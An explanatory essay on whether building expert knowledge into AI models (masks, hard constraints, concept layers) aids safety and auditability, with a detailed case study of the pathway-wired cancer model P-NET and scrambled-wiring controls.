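# Building expert knowledge into AI models or letting them learn it: the evidence on safety

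## What it means to build knowledge into a model

Built-in structure is any part of an AI system that designers fix from expert knowledge and that training cannot change. For example, a medical model may contain only the connections listed in a database of human biology, or a robot may have a rule that stops its arm short of a person. The alternative is to give a general-purpose model many examples and let training find the structure. Advocates of built-in structure expect it to improve safety by letting people state in advance what the system will do and trace afterwards why it did it. However, the structure comes from a curated source, meaning a database, rule set, map, label list or grammar that people have made or checked, and the system inherits that source's gaps and errors.

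Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks. A network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number, called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training usually starts with random weights. For each example, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough of these steps, the weights hold what the network has learned. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) write that people struggle to tell why such a network produced a given output, and that networks perform poorly on inputs very different from their training examples.

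Fixing part of a network in advance means that training cannot change that part. Deleting a connection, for instance, is equivalent to holding its weight at zero permanently. Choosing sensible starting weights does not fix them, because training can overwrite them; d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that knowledge inserted this way may disappear as training continues.

### Where knowledge can enter

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, sorted the literature by the stage at which knowledge enters: the training data, the set of models that training can choose from, the learning procedure, or the finished model's output. Knowledge in the data or the learning procedure only influences what a network learns. Built-in structure in the strict sense restricts the possible models or acts on their output, and it comes in five common forms.

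- Designers can restrict the connections. In P-NET, a cancer model, a gene feeds only into the biological pathways to which a public database assigns it. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025), a review of such networks, counted twelve that rely on one database, Reactome.
- A layer in the middle can consist of quantities that people have named. An X-ray model with such a layer, a concept bottleneck, first scores findings such as fluid around the lung and then computes its diagnosis from those scores alone.
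- Separate modules can communicate through a fixed interface. One part of a self-driving car turns camera images into a list of vehicles and pedestrians, and the planner works from the list.
- Limits on the output act at the last step. A text generator can block every next word that a grammar does not allow.
- A safety filter can stand between the model and the world. The model proposes a movement, and the filter changes it if the movement would break a stated rule.

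Some built-in structure is so common that few people think of it as knowledge. For example, image networks commonly use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in the picture, because moving an object doesn't change what it is. But d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that in practice most convolutional networks fall somewhat short of treating an object the same wherever it appears, so this property still needs to be checked.

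### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint makes some behaviour impossible, while a soft constraint only discourages it, usually through a penalty in the loss that enough evidence can outweigh. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing prevents the network from breaking the rule once it is in use. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) points out that this risk is greatest on inputs unlike the training data.

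*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) compares the two directly. Its hard constraint is an extra layer at the end of the network that moves any forbidden output to the edge of the permitted region. Suppose the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, and the network computes (3, 5). The layer raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1, returning (4, 4). An output of (6, 5) passes through unchanged.

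They then trained controllers to steer a simulated wheeled robot around two obstacles. The plain network's largest violation of the safety condition, summed over a run, was 157.62. A penalty in training cut this to 6.92, and the extra layer cut it to zero. On the control objective, where lower is better, the layer scored about 8 percent worse than the penalty (519 against 480). A conventional filter, attached to a controller designed without the obstacles in mind, also produced no violations but scored 948. So the hard constraint worsened performance only slightly here, provided the network was trained with it in place.

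In a second experiment, Min and Azizan trained the networks to fit a curve while avoiding certain regions. They used 50 training points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested the networks on the wider range from −2 to 2. The penalised network's worst violation was 3.70, no better than the 3.16 of a network with no penalty. The network with the hard constraint again had no violations.

When the data contradict the expert knowledge, a soft constraint lets the network settle on a compromise between the two. D'Avila Garcez and Odense expect such contradictions, since existing knowledge is often partial and may contain errors. Choosing a hard constraint therefore means relying on the source of the knowledge to be right.

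### Predictable and auditable

A system is predictable if someone can state, before it runs, what it will or will not do and under what conditions that statement holds. Min and Azizan's robot is guaranteed to stay safe only if its designers know its dynamics, the equations that describe how it moves in response to a command. On a wet floor those equations would be wrong, and the robot could slide into the obstacle even though the layer still enforced its inequality exactly. A guarantee that holds only if the model of the world or the source behind it is right is a conditional guarantee.

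A system is auditable if an outsider can trace an output to named parts and check that those parts caused it. Checking the cause is harder than tracing the output. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) observes that an explanation can satisfy a human reader without matching the model's internal mechanism, and that plausible explanations do not make a model safer if they are plausible for the wrong reasons. An auditor can test an explanation by changing the part it names and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. For example, the label "fluid around the lung" on a neuron is unverified until someone alters the neuron's value and checks the effect on the diagnosis.

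Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to act as people intend, care about opacity because it makes it hard to determine which values a model has learned. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that training on human ratings can produce good behaviour without any assurance about the reasoning behind it. They survey mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer networks after training. Researchers split a network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, test it by intervening in the network, and start again when the test fails. The main obstacle is superposition, in which networks represent more concepts in their layers than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

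A system designed to be readable might save researchers much of this work, because its parts are named before training starts. This needs testing, since the names describe what the designers intended each part to represent, and training may have led a part to represent something else. Most designers also aren't aiming for readability. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) notes that the taxonomy of informed machine learning treats interpretability as a side effect.

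### The Bitter Lesson and the replies to it

The best-known case against building knowledge into models is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off and the knowledge eventually hinders further progress. He concludes that designers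 should build in only the methods that can discover structure, chiefly search and learning.

Sutton's argument has held up well. Even *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which argues for specialised systems, accepts it. The paper expects that, with scale, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, though the system will still benefit from specialising in them. But Sutton's essay is about performance. It does not discuss whether anyone can predict or audit the system that performs best, so a reader can accept all of it and still want a hard limit on what a robot arm can do.

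Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that the celebrated image networks already contained human knowledge, in the form of convolution, and that "learning everything" only moves the human effort into designing networks and assembling data. To illustrate the drawback, he cited a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network could not reliably identify colour under changing light. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, found the same shift in human effort in a review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised designs. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried text-based models first, found them inadequate, and put structural components back.

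Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued that the main issue is how much data is available. In a reply quoted by Clark (2019) in *Import AI 143*, he wrote that a model with enough data needs little human guidance, but that human knowledge must fill the gaps when data is scarce, as with self-driving cars. Data is scarcest for rare dangerous events, because nobody can collect a million examples of a child running out from behind a van. Slow feedback also limits data. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) argues that when each trial takes long enough, gathering around a million data points becomes practically impossible, although its own experiment, on programming graphics chips, involved waits of only minutes.

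*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that Sutton's lesson applies only in stable conditions. When conditions shift, it says, experts filter out accidental patterns, as when a physician refuses to let a model use a patient's time of admission as a predictor. The paper also claims that no amount of data could teach a model to ignore such patterns. That seems too strong, because records from hospitals with different admission routines might do so, although those records often don't exist.

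Of the arguments for building knowledge into a model, the need for guarantees is the one that scale weakens least. More data can make violations rarer, but a low rate on past cases doesn't guarantee that the next case will comply. Von Rueden and colleagues list natural laws and regulatory or security guidelines among the constraints that a purely data-driven model may fail to meet. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, recommends logic solvers when people can write their requirements down. These programs search for answers that satisfy every stated condition.

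Chemistry offers a direct test of Sutton's view, with mixed results. The task is to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, and the knowledge that can be built in is a symmetry: if the molecule rotates, the forces must rotate with it. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that error falls as a power of computation C, roughly C^−0.14 for a network without the symmetry and C^−0.40 for the most structured one. Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 28 percent for the first network and 60 percent for the second, so the advantage of built-in structure grows with scale, contrary to Sutton's prediction. Penalizing the unstructured network for breaking the symmetry did not change its exponent.

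Yet Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained a Transformer, the general-purpose design behind language models, on data from the same collection with no physics built in. The billion-weight model's accuracy was competitive with that of a physics-based network given the same training computation. It also learned by itself to let the influence between atoms fade with distance. The two results are hard to compare because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unstructured network was of a different type; they had found plain Transformers unstable to scale on this task. Rotational symmetry is also an exact law, so success with it is weak evidence for building in a pathway database or a road map, which people compile and can get wrong.

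### Wrong links and missing links

A source can be wrong in two ways, which have very different consequences. Suppose a quantity y equals 2a + 3b, where a and b are measurements, and a third measurement, c, is unrelated to y. All three vary independently, each with mean zero and variance one. A one-neuron model predicts y as a weighted sum of whichever measurements the source links to y.

If the source lists all three, the mistaken link from c does no harm, because training on enough examples brings the weights to 2, 3 and 0. If the source omits b, b's weight stays at zero, and the average squared error can't fall below 3² = 9, however many examples there are.

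The omission can also mislead an auditor. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5, training raises the weight on a from 2 to 3.5 to compensate for the missing b, and the error drops to 6.75. An auditor who reads the weights will then overrate a and never learn that b matters. A soft constraint would instead let b's weight grow with more data. If a and b are again independent and the total squared error includes a penalty of 100 times the square of b's weight, that weight reaches about 1.5 after a hundred examples and 2.97 after ten thousand.

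Training removes an unnecessary link between an input c and the output y only if the data show that the link is unnecessary. With few examples, the weight on c fits noise. If c happens to correlate with y in the training data, as time of admission might correlate with illness, the model keeps the weight on c.

Many molecular models exclude links between atoms beyond a fixed distance, which cuts off longer-range forces abruptly, whereas Kreiman and colleagues' Transformer learned a smooth decline with distance. How much excluding links hurts accuracy depends on the task. On a pair of water molecules, both their model and a symmetry-constrained graph network reproduced the reference energies accurately. As a commenter on Brooks's post pointed out, built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and it is not obvious how to do that.

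A filter or output limit that wrongly forbids a safe movement makes the robot less useful, and training cannot bring that movement back. If the rules omit a dangerous movement, they offer no protection against it, and people may trust the robot more because it has these safeguards.

Three questions therefore apply to any system with built-in structure. What does the structure guarantee, and under what conditions? Do interventions on the human-readable parts confirm that they explain what the system does? If the source of the built-in knowledge is wrong, does anyone notice, and can evidence correct the system?

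## A cancer model wired from a pathway database

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein. Proteins act on one another, and a series of these interactions that leads to a particular result is called a pathway. One pathway stops damaged cells from dividing. It depends on the gene TP53, but the protein made from another gene, MDM4, can shut it down by binding to the TP53 protein and covering the part that switches other genes on. In a tumour with many extra copies of MDM4, the pathway may therefore stop working even though TP53 is intact.

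Reactome is a public database of human pathways that experts compile by hand. It lists the genes in each pathway and groups narrow processes under broad ones in a hierarchy. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes P-NET, a neural network built from this hierarchy. P-NET uses the DNA changes in a prostate tumour to predict whether the tumour is primary or belongs to the metastatic, treatment-resistant form of the disease. The team wanted a model they could read, as well as an accurate one, so that they could learn which genes drive resistance.

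### From database to network

P-NET takes three measurements for each gene: whether the gene is mutated in the tumour, whether the tumour has extra copies of it, and whether copies are missing. Each gene has one node, which receives only that gene's three measurements. The gene nodes feed into five layers of pathway nodes, which cover 3,007 pathways and run from narrow processes to broad ones. A gene node connects only to the pathways that list the gene, and a pathway node connects only to its parents in Reactome's hierarchy. Training sets the strength of each connection but can't add new ones.

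A connection mask enforces this. Each layer computes

h = f((M∘W)x + b)

where x holds the values of the nodes in one layer and h the values in the next. W is the matrix of weights, b adds a constant to each node, and f is a fixed function (here tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1). M is the mask, a matrix of the same shape as W with a 1 wherever Reactome lists a connection and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry, so any weight that meets a 0 drops out.

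Suppose there are three genes and two pathways, and the database puts genes A and B in pathway 1 and genes B and C in pathway 2. The weights below are made up.

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway 1: mask | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pathway 1: weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pathway 1: weights after masking | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pathway 2: mask | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pathway 2: weights | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
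| Pathway 2: weights after masking | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

If a tumour's gene nodes have the values 0.5, 1 and 1, and b is zero, pathway 1 receives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, which tanh turns into 0.60. Pathway 2 receives −0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, which becomes 0.29. Without the mask, gene C would have added 0.9 to pathway 1's input, raising its value to 0.92.

If gene C's value falls from 1 to 0, pathway 2 drops to −0.20 and pathway 1 stays at 0.60. Gene C cannot affect pathway 1 in any tumour, even after more training, because the mask stays fixed.

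The mask guarantees that a gene cannot influence a pathway node unless the database provides a route between them. But P-NET also makes a separate prediction from each hidden layer, including the gene layer, and averages these predictions to get its final answer. A gene can therefore affect the result without going through a pathway node, and an auditor who inspects only those nodes will miss part of what the model does.

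The mask also reduces P-NET to about 71,000 weights. A dense network with the same nodes, in which every node connects to every node in the next layer, would have more than 270 million. Over 94 percent of those would be in the first layer, connecting every measurement to every gene.

### How well P-NET predicts

Elmarakeby and colleagues had data on 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 metastatic. They used 80 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen metastatic tumour higher than a randomly chosen primary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. P-NET's accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for calling every tumour primary. Logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines all did worse than P-NET.

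P-NET correctly classified 73 percent of the primary tumours and 80 percent of the metastatic tumours from two other studies. Some of its mistakes may have been informative, because patients whose primary tumours it wrongly scored as metastatic were more likely to have the cancer return, as measured by blood tests, than patients whose primary tumours had low scores.

The team then ranked the genes by their contribution to the predictions. Well-known prostate cancer genes such as TP53 ranked near the top, as did MDM4, whose role in treatment resistance was much less clear. When the team disabled MDM4 in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the number of viable cells fell by about 50 to 80 percent over 12 days. This is good evidence that MDM4 matters to these cells, but weak evidence for the value of the pathway wiring. High amplification of MDM4 was far more common in the resistant tumours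 than in the primary ones, so counting gene copies would have pointed to it too.

To find out whether P-NET's design helped, its developers compared it with a dense network that had the same number of weights, training both on samples of 100 to 811 tumours. P-NET's average AUC was higher at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 tumours. That fits Max Welling's argument that human knowledge is most useful when data is scarce. P-NET also beat a network with the same number of neurons and layers but far more weights (14 million).

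Neither comparison isolates the effect of the biology. P-NET's connections follow Reactome, but they are also sparse, so each node receives input from only a few others. Sparsity can help by itself, because a node with few inputs has fewer ways to fit noise. Separating the two effects requires a randomised control, which is a copy of the model with the same number of connections placed at random. The original study did not include this control, though it is easy to run because P-NET builds its layers automatically from a file of gene sets, and a user can supply a scrambled file instead.

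### Scrambling the pathways

*Sparsity is All You Need* supplied the missing control for P-NET and 14 similar models. The researchers found 20 pathway-based networks in the literature and could run 15 of them; the other five lacked usable code or data. The models' tasks included predicting cancer survival, drug response and Alzheimer's disease.

To scramble a model, the researchers wrote its gene-to-pathway links as a matrix of zeros and ones and shuffled the ones. They kept the number of genes in each pathway the same, and every arrangement that did so was equally likely. In the three-gene example, each of the two pathways can be linked to any two genes. That gives three choices per pathway and nine possible wirings, including the database's. In another wiring, both pathways are linked to genes A and C, and gene B has no links. For models that also had links between pathways, the researchers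 tried scrambling those too.

They ran each model and its scrambled copy 20 times, each time with a new random split of the data into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Where a model's published code specified its training settings, both versions used them. Otherwise, the researchers tuned the settings on the biological version, which would, if anything, have given that version an advantage.

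None of the 15 models did significantly better with its real pathways than with scrambled ones. Three did significantly better with the scrambled ones, although the gains were small. For example, DeepKEGG, which predicts whether a cancer will return, had an AUC of 0.897 with scrambled pathways and 0.892 with real ones. P-NET's results were as follows.

| P-NET's wiring | Mean AUC over 20 runs | Standard deviation |
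|---|---|---|
| Reactome | 0.899 | 0.021 |
| Gene-to-pathway links scrambled | 0.896 | 0.024 |
| Pathway-to-pathway links scrambled | 0.887 | 0.025 |
| Both scrambled | 0.892 | 0.027 |

The real wiring scored slightly higher here, and with this much variation between runs, 20 runs could easily miss a true advantage of 0.01. Reactome may therefore improve P-NET's accuracy, but the experiment shows that any improvement is small.

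Averages can also hide large differences. MPVNN, one of the three models that did better when scrambled, predicts survival for ten types of cancer. Its score is the share of patient pairs it ranks correctly by survival. Scrambling raised the score for colorectal cancer from 0.651 to 0.746 but lowered it for liver cancer from 0.710 to 0.598. The scrambled version scored higher for six cancers and the real one for three, with one tie. The pathway seems to suit some cancers and not others, rather than being useless for all of them, though MPVNN is unusual in relying on a single pathway.

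The researchers checked whether their first scramble had given an unusual result. For five of the faster models, not including P-NET, they generated 30 different random wirings and ran each 20 times. The first scramble was typical. They also removed the most predictive genes step by step, in case a few strong genes were masking the contribution of the pathways. The real and scrambled versions performed about equally well throughout.

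Biology might still supply the right amount of sparsity, even if the particular links don't matter. Pathway databases typically leave out 97 to 99 percent of possible connections. To test whether this level helps, the researchers randomly removed between 60 and 99 percent of connections in the same five models. The pathway-derived level was never significantly better than the best random level, and for two models, DeepKEGG and BINN, it was significantly worse. The researchers chose the best random level using the test results, which overstates its performance, and they advise anyone building such a model to choose the level on separate validation data.

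### What scrambling does to the explanations

Defenders of pathway models can argue that a model people can interpret is worth having even if it performs no better. *Sparsity is All You Need* tested part of this claim by comparing how models ranked features when their pathways were real and when they were scrambled. Known tumour genes made up 21 of the 100 highest-ranked features in DeepKEGG and 20 in its scrambled copy. A model for Alzheimer's disease gave significantly more weight to known Alzheimer's genes whether its pathways were real or not. For two other models, the full feature rankings from the real and scrambled versions had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56, so they were similar but far from identical.

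These tests cover the genes, which keep their correct names when the pathways are scrambled. If a gene differs strongly between patients and healthy people, almost any network will find it. Scrambling does make the pathway names meaningless, because a node named "cell cycle" then collects an arbitrary set of genes. The researchers therefore had to leave one model, PathCNN, out of this comparison, since its explanations consist of whole pathways. The experiment shows that people don't need pathway wiring to find disease genes, but it doesn't show whether the nodes in the unscrambled models represent the pathways they are named after.

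It does remove one reason for trusting those names, because good predictions don't show that the model has the right biology. If a hospital received a copy of P-NET with both sets of links scrambled, the model's AUC would be about 0.89 instead of 0.90. Nobody would notice anything wrong from that score, so an auditor has to check the pathway nodes directly.

### The same result in bowel disease

Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, found the same problem with their own model. They trained it to predict inflammatory bowel disease from the protein-coding DNA of 3,318 patients and 480 people without the disease. Their network connected each gene to one of its pathways in KEGG, another pathway database. It reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.759 when the same number of connections were placed at random.

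KEGG had little chance to help, because it had no pathway for 15,219 of the 23,177 genes, and the team had to connect all of these to a single dummy node. Limiting each gene to one pathway might also have lowered the score, but a version with every KEGG link did no better (0.756). The network scored 0.753 even without a pathway layer, so any wiring had little room to improve it.

The number of connections mattered more than their arrangement. A fully connected layer, with 6.5 million weights instead of about 25,000, lowered the AUC to 0.743. Letting training choose which connections to keep also gave worse results than choosing them at random, probably because it gave the network another way to fit noise. The best predictions, with an AUC of 0.776, came from averaging 100 randomly wired networks that each used only three quarters of the genes, so accuracy alone gave Verplaetse and colleagues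 no reason to keep the biological wiring.

### Networks where the real wiring won

The best evidence on the other side comes from Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*. Their networks follow the path of signals through a cell in reverse. Gene activity feeds into nodes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Those nodes feed into nodes for signalling proteins, which feed into a node for a receptor on the cell's surface. One network used the gene activity of a single T cell, a type of immune cell, to predict whether the experimenters had stimulated its receptor. Trained and tested on 1,735 cells, it reached a median AUC of 0.984, about as good as the best dense networks, which had many times more connections.

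They scrambled this network by swapping links in pairs. If A connects to X and B to Y, a swap connects A to Y and B to X, so each node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links. The scrambled networks generally made worse predictions than the original.

This is a much stricter control than the shuffling in *Sparsity is All You Need*. In the three-gene example, gene B has two links and must keep both, so the only alternative to the real wiring is for genes A and C to trade places. The stricter control matters because biological networks have hubs, such as genes that take part in many pathways. Pairwise swaps preserve these hubs, while a shuffle that ignores how many pathways each gene belongs to destroys them.

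Before correction, the scrambled networks highlighted known regulators of T cells about as well as the real network did, partly because they kept its hubs, and well-connected nodes receive high importance whatever the data. Fortelny and Bock corrected for this by training each network again on artificial data in which every gene was equally informative, then comparing the two sets of importance scores. After the correction, the real network was among the best at highlighting known regulators, and the scrambled networks that matched it were those most similar to it. Unlike the gene rankings discussed above, this result is evidence that real wiring can make the hidden nodes more meaningful.

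In *DeepGAMI*, Chandrashekar, Alatkar and colleagues (2023) also found an advantage for real wiring. Their model predicts brain disorders from DNA variants and gene activity, using the same kind of mask as P-NET. The links come from measurements of which variants are associated with changes in a gene's activity, and from maps of which transcription factors regulate which genes. The real wiring beat random wiring in all three tasks they tried, two on schizophrenia and one on Alzheimer's disease. A partly random version performed between the two.

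This comparison is hard to interpret because Chandrashekar and colleagues do not say whether the random networks had as many links as the real ones. The description of the partly random version suggests that they may not have. In that version, each real link had an 80 percent chance of being included, and each absent link had a 20 percent chance. If 1 percent of all possible links are real, this procedure, taken literally, would include about 21 percent of possible links, and only one in 26 of those would be real. Such a network would be much denser than the real one as well as less biological, and the bowel disease study shows that density alone can lower accuracy.

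### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Source of the links | What the random version kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparsity is All You Need* | Pathway databases, mostly Reactome and KEGG | Number of genes in each pathway | No significant advantage for real links in 15 models; random links better in 3 |
| Verplaetse and colleagues | KEGG | Total number of links | No difference |
| Fortelny and Bock | Databases of signalling and gene regulation | Number of links into and out of every node | Real links generally better |
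| Chandrashekar and colleagues | Measured variant effects and gene regulation | Unclear | Real links better in 3 tasks |

Differences in density might account for the DeepGAMI result, but the method of scrambling can't explain why Fortelny and Bock's network benefited from its real links when the pathway models did not. A looser shuffle destroys more of the biology, so the real wiring should outperform it more easily. Yet the pathway models, which were tested against the looser shuffle, showed no advantage.

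Some of the drop may have technical causes unrelated to biology. Fortelny and Bock built their network from the shortest routes between the receptor and the transcription factors, and swapping links can change the length of those routes. They also trained the scrambled networks with settings chosen for the real one, and very sparse networks can be difficult to train.

I think the kind of link matters more. 

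A pathway database groups genes that take part in the same process, but their activity or mutations don't necessarily go together. Genes controlled by the same transcription factor tend to become more or less active together, so a node that pools them can average out measurement noise, which is heavy in single-cell data. A node that pools unrelated genes can't do this. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require applying both kinds of scrambling to both kinds of network.

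The cell type or tissue in which a link occurs may matter too. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, Evans, Mills and colleagues (2024) argue for building known interactions into models of drug response, because this greatly narrows the range of functions that training has to search. But they warn that most databases don't record the kind of cell in which an interaction occurs, so a listed link may be inactive in the tissue under study. DeepGAMI's variant links for schizophrenia came from the frontal cortex, as did its patient data, whereas Reactome's pathways are not specific to the prostate.

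### How much data the pathways need

Another explanation is that the pathway models had too little data to make use of their pathways. P-NET's own group studied how much data the model needs in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025). They simulated patients in two classes and added two kinds of signal. In the first, individual genes differed between the classes, for instance by mutating more often in one. In the second, no single gene differed, but a group of genes varied together in one class and not in the other. Wiring that groups related genes should help most with the second kind.

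With 1,000 samples, strengthening the group signal rarely improved P-NET's predictions. With 10,000 samples, the group signal alone could raise the area under its precision-recall curve from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.88. Even then, the share of group-signal genes that P-NET recovered fell from 0.8 to 0.6 when individual genes also differed strongly between the classes, which is an easier signal to learn.

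The original P-NET study had 1,013 tumours, so the model probably relied mostly on individual genes. Any wiring that carries each gene's value to the output would allow this, which would explain why scrambling made so little difference. This explanation is still an inference, because the simulations varied the data and not the wiring. The bowel disease study also supports it, because its network outperformed a simple additive model, which ignores interactions between genes, only once it had about 3,000 people to train on.

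P-NET can also miss signals from rare mutations. Miller and colleagues added an artificial signal to a single gene in real prostate cancer data and varied how common the gene's mutations were. P-NET did best when 5 to 20 percent of the comparison group had the mutation. At 0.1 percent, it missed even strong signals, as did a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

The patients had on average less than one harmful inherited mutation each, and P-NET learned almost nothing from these mutations alone. It scored 0.5 or less even on the patients it had trained on, and the random forest beat it on new patients. Adding the inherited mutations to the tumour data didn't improve P-NET's predictions either. But the addition moved BRCA2, a gene whose inherited mutations are known to contribute to the spread of prostate cancer, from 388th to 78th in the model's ranking of 4,854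 genes.

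## What the cancer model inherits from its database

BRCA2's jump shows that a gene's rank in P-NET can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. This matters because researchers use the ranking to choose genes for laboratory tests, as they did with MDM4. A rank depends on the patients' data, but also on the random weights at the start of training and the links from Reactome, neither of which is evidence about these tumours.

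### How P-NET scores its nodes

Elmarakeby and colleagues used a method called DeepLIFT, which compares P-NET's output for one tumour with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the nodes of a layer. If a tumour raises the output by 0.6, DeepLIFT might credit 0.4 to one gene, 0.3 to another and −0.1 to a third, which add up to 0.6. To get a node's importance score, they summed its credits over the test tumours and dropped the sign.

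The model's developers knew that genes listed in many pathways might get inflated scores, so they divided a node's score by its number of links, but only if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. A node whose number of links was four standard deviations above the average kept its full score.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, checked whether these scores can be trusted. They also reviewed 25 models of this type. The developers of only one had trained it repeatedly to see whether its explanations stayed the same, and the developers of only one other had compared its explanations with those of a network trained on meaningless labels.

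### Fifty retrainings

They first reproduced P-NET's published scores using the original random seed, which determines the program's random choices, including the network's starting weights. Then they retrained the network on the same data 50 times, changing only the seed. All the copies predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept roughly their published scores, but a substantial number did not. In the two layers with the broadest pathways, the top-ranked node in the published model came second in the retrained copies.

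DTox, a similar network that predicts whether a chemical is toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two retrained copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of copies gave nearly opposite explanations.

Fortelny and Bock had already shown why this happens. In a small simulated network, they gave two nodes the same information. The trained network could rely on either node, depending on its starting weights. Across retrainings, when one node's weight was high, the other's was usually low (a correlation of −0.79). They fixed this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of nodes at each training step so that the network can't depend on a single node. The correlation rose to 0.99. In their T cell network, 10 percent dropout raised the median correlation between retrained copies from 0.74 to 0.91 and barely changed the AUC, which was 0.984 without dropout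 and 0.982 with it.

P-NET's developers have since confirmed that its gene rankings are unstable. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the 20 highest-ranked genes across repeated runs. Sparse networks, including P-NET, were more stable than dense ones but far less stable than random forests and support vector machines. The problem also affects other biomedical networks. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, a study of antibiotic resistance in a bacterium, trained a network with five different seeds and listed the 50 most important genes each time. On average, two of these lists shared only about 24 genes.

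Averaging the scores of many retrained copies reduces this randomness. It can't remove an error that all the copies share.

### Scores that come from the wiring

To look for shared errors, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every gene was equally informative, the same control that Fortelny and Bock had used. Every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic tumour, and every gene was normal in every primary tumour. Some nodes still scored much higher than others, and the scores were similar each time the model was retrained, so the differences must come from the network's wiring.

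A toy network from Fortelny and Bock shows how wiring can affect the credit a node gets. The ten nodes in the bottom layer are equally informative; two feed into node A and eight into node B. If all ten contribute equally to the output, B passes on 80 percent of the signal and A 20 percent. B therefore gets four times as much credit as A, just because it has more inputs.

In P-NET, a node's importance score rose with the number of nodes that can reach it through a chain of links, and with the number of shortest routes through the network that include it. The number of direct links mattered less, so the developers' correction, which used only direct links, left much of the bias in place. The gene nodes all have the same three inputs, but a gene that belongs to many pathways has more routes to the output.

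In another control, Esser-Skala and Fortelny kept the real mutation data but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random. The network's AUC on test tumours was close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. Its importance scores were still about the usual size, and their correlation with the scores from the real labels was 0.48. So a network can produce a ranking that partly resembles the real one without learning anything about prostate cancer.

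To correct the scores with this control, they averaged each node's scores across the retrained networks, put the real and shuffled results on the same scale, and subtracted the shuffled score from the real one. A positive result means the node matters more than it would with random labels.

The gene AR kept a large positive score. It carries the instructions for the androgen receptor, through which male hormones drive prostate cancer. MDM4's score also stayed positive, in line with the laboratory results. TP53's score became negative, because the gene scored higher with random labels than with real ones. TP53 is still an established driver of metastatic prostate cancer, but its high rank in P-NET is poor evidence for that role, since it would have ranked high even with random labels.

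Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute TP53's result to bias from the network, since the gene takes part in many processes. How often it is mutated may also contribute. Shuffling the labels leaves the mutation data unchanged, and a gene mutated in many tumours gives the network more chances to fit noise. Miller and colleagues saw this effect in simulations with no true signal, where P-NET ranked a gene higher the more often it was mutated.

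The correction can also hide nodes that matter. If a node already has the highest possible score in the control, it can't score higher with real data. In Fortelny and Bock's T cell network, the T cell receptor and ZAP70, a protein that relays its signal, had the maximum score in both the control and the real data, so neither was listed as significant, although the network's task was to detect whether the receptor had been active.

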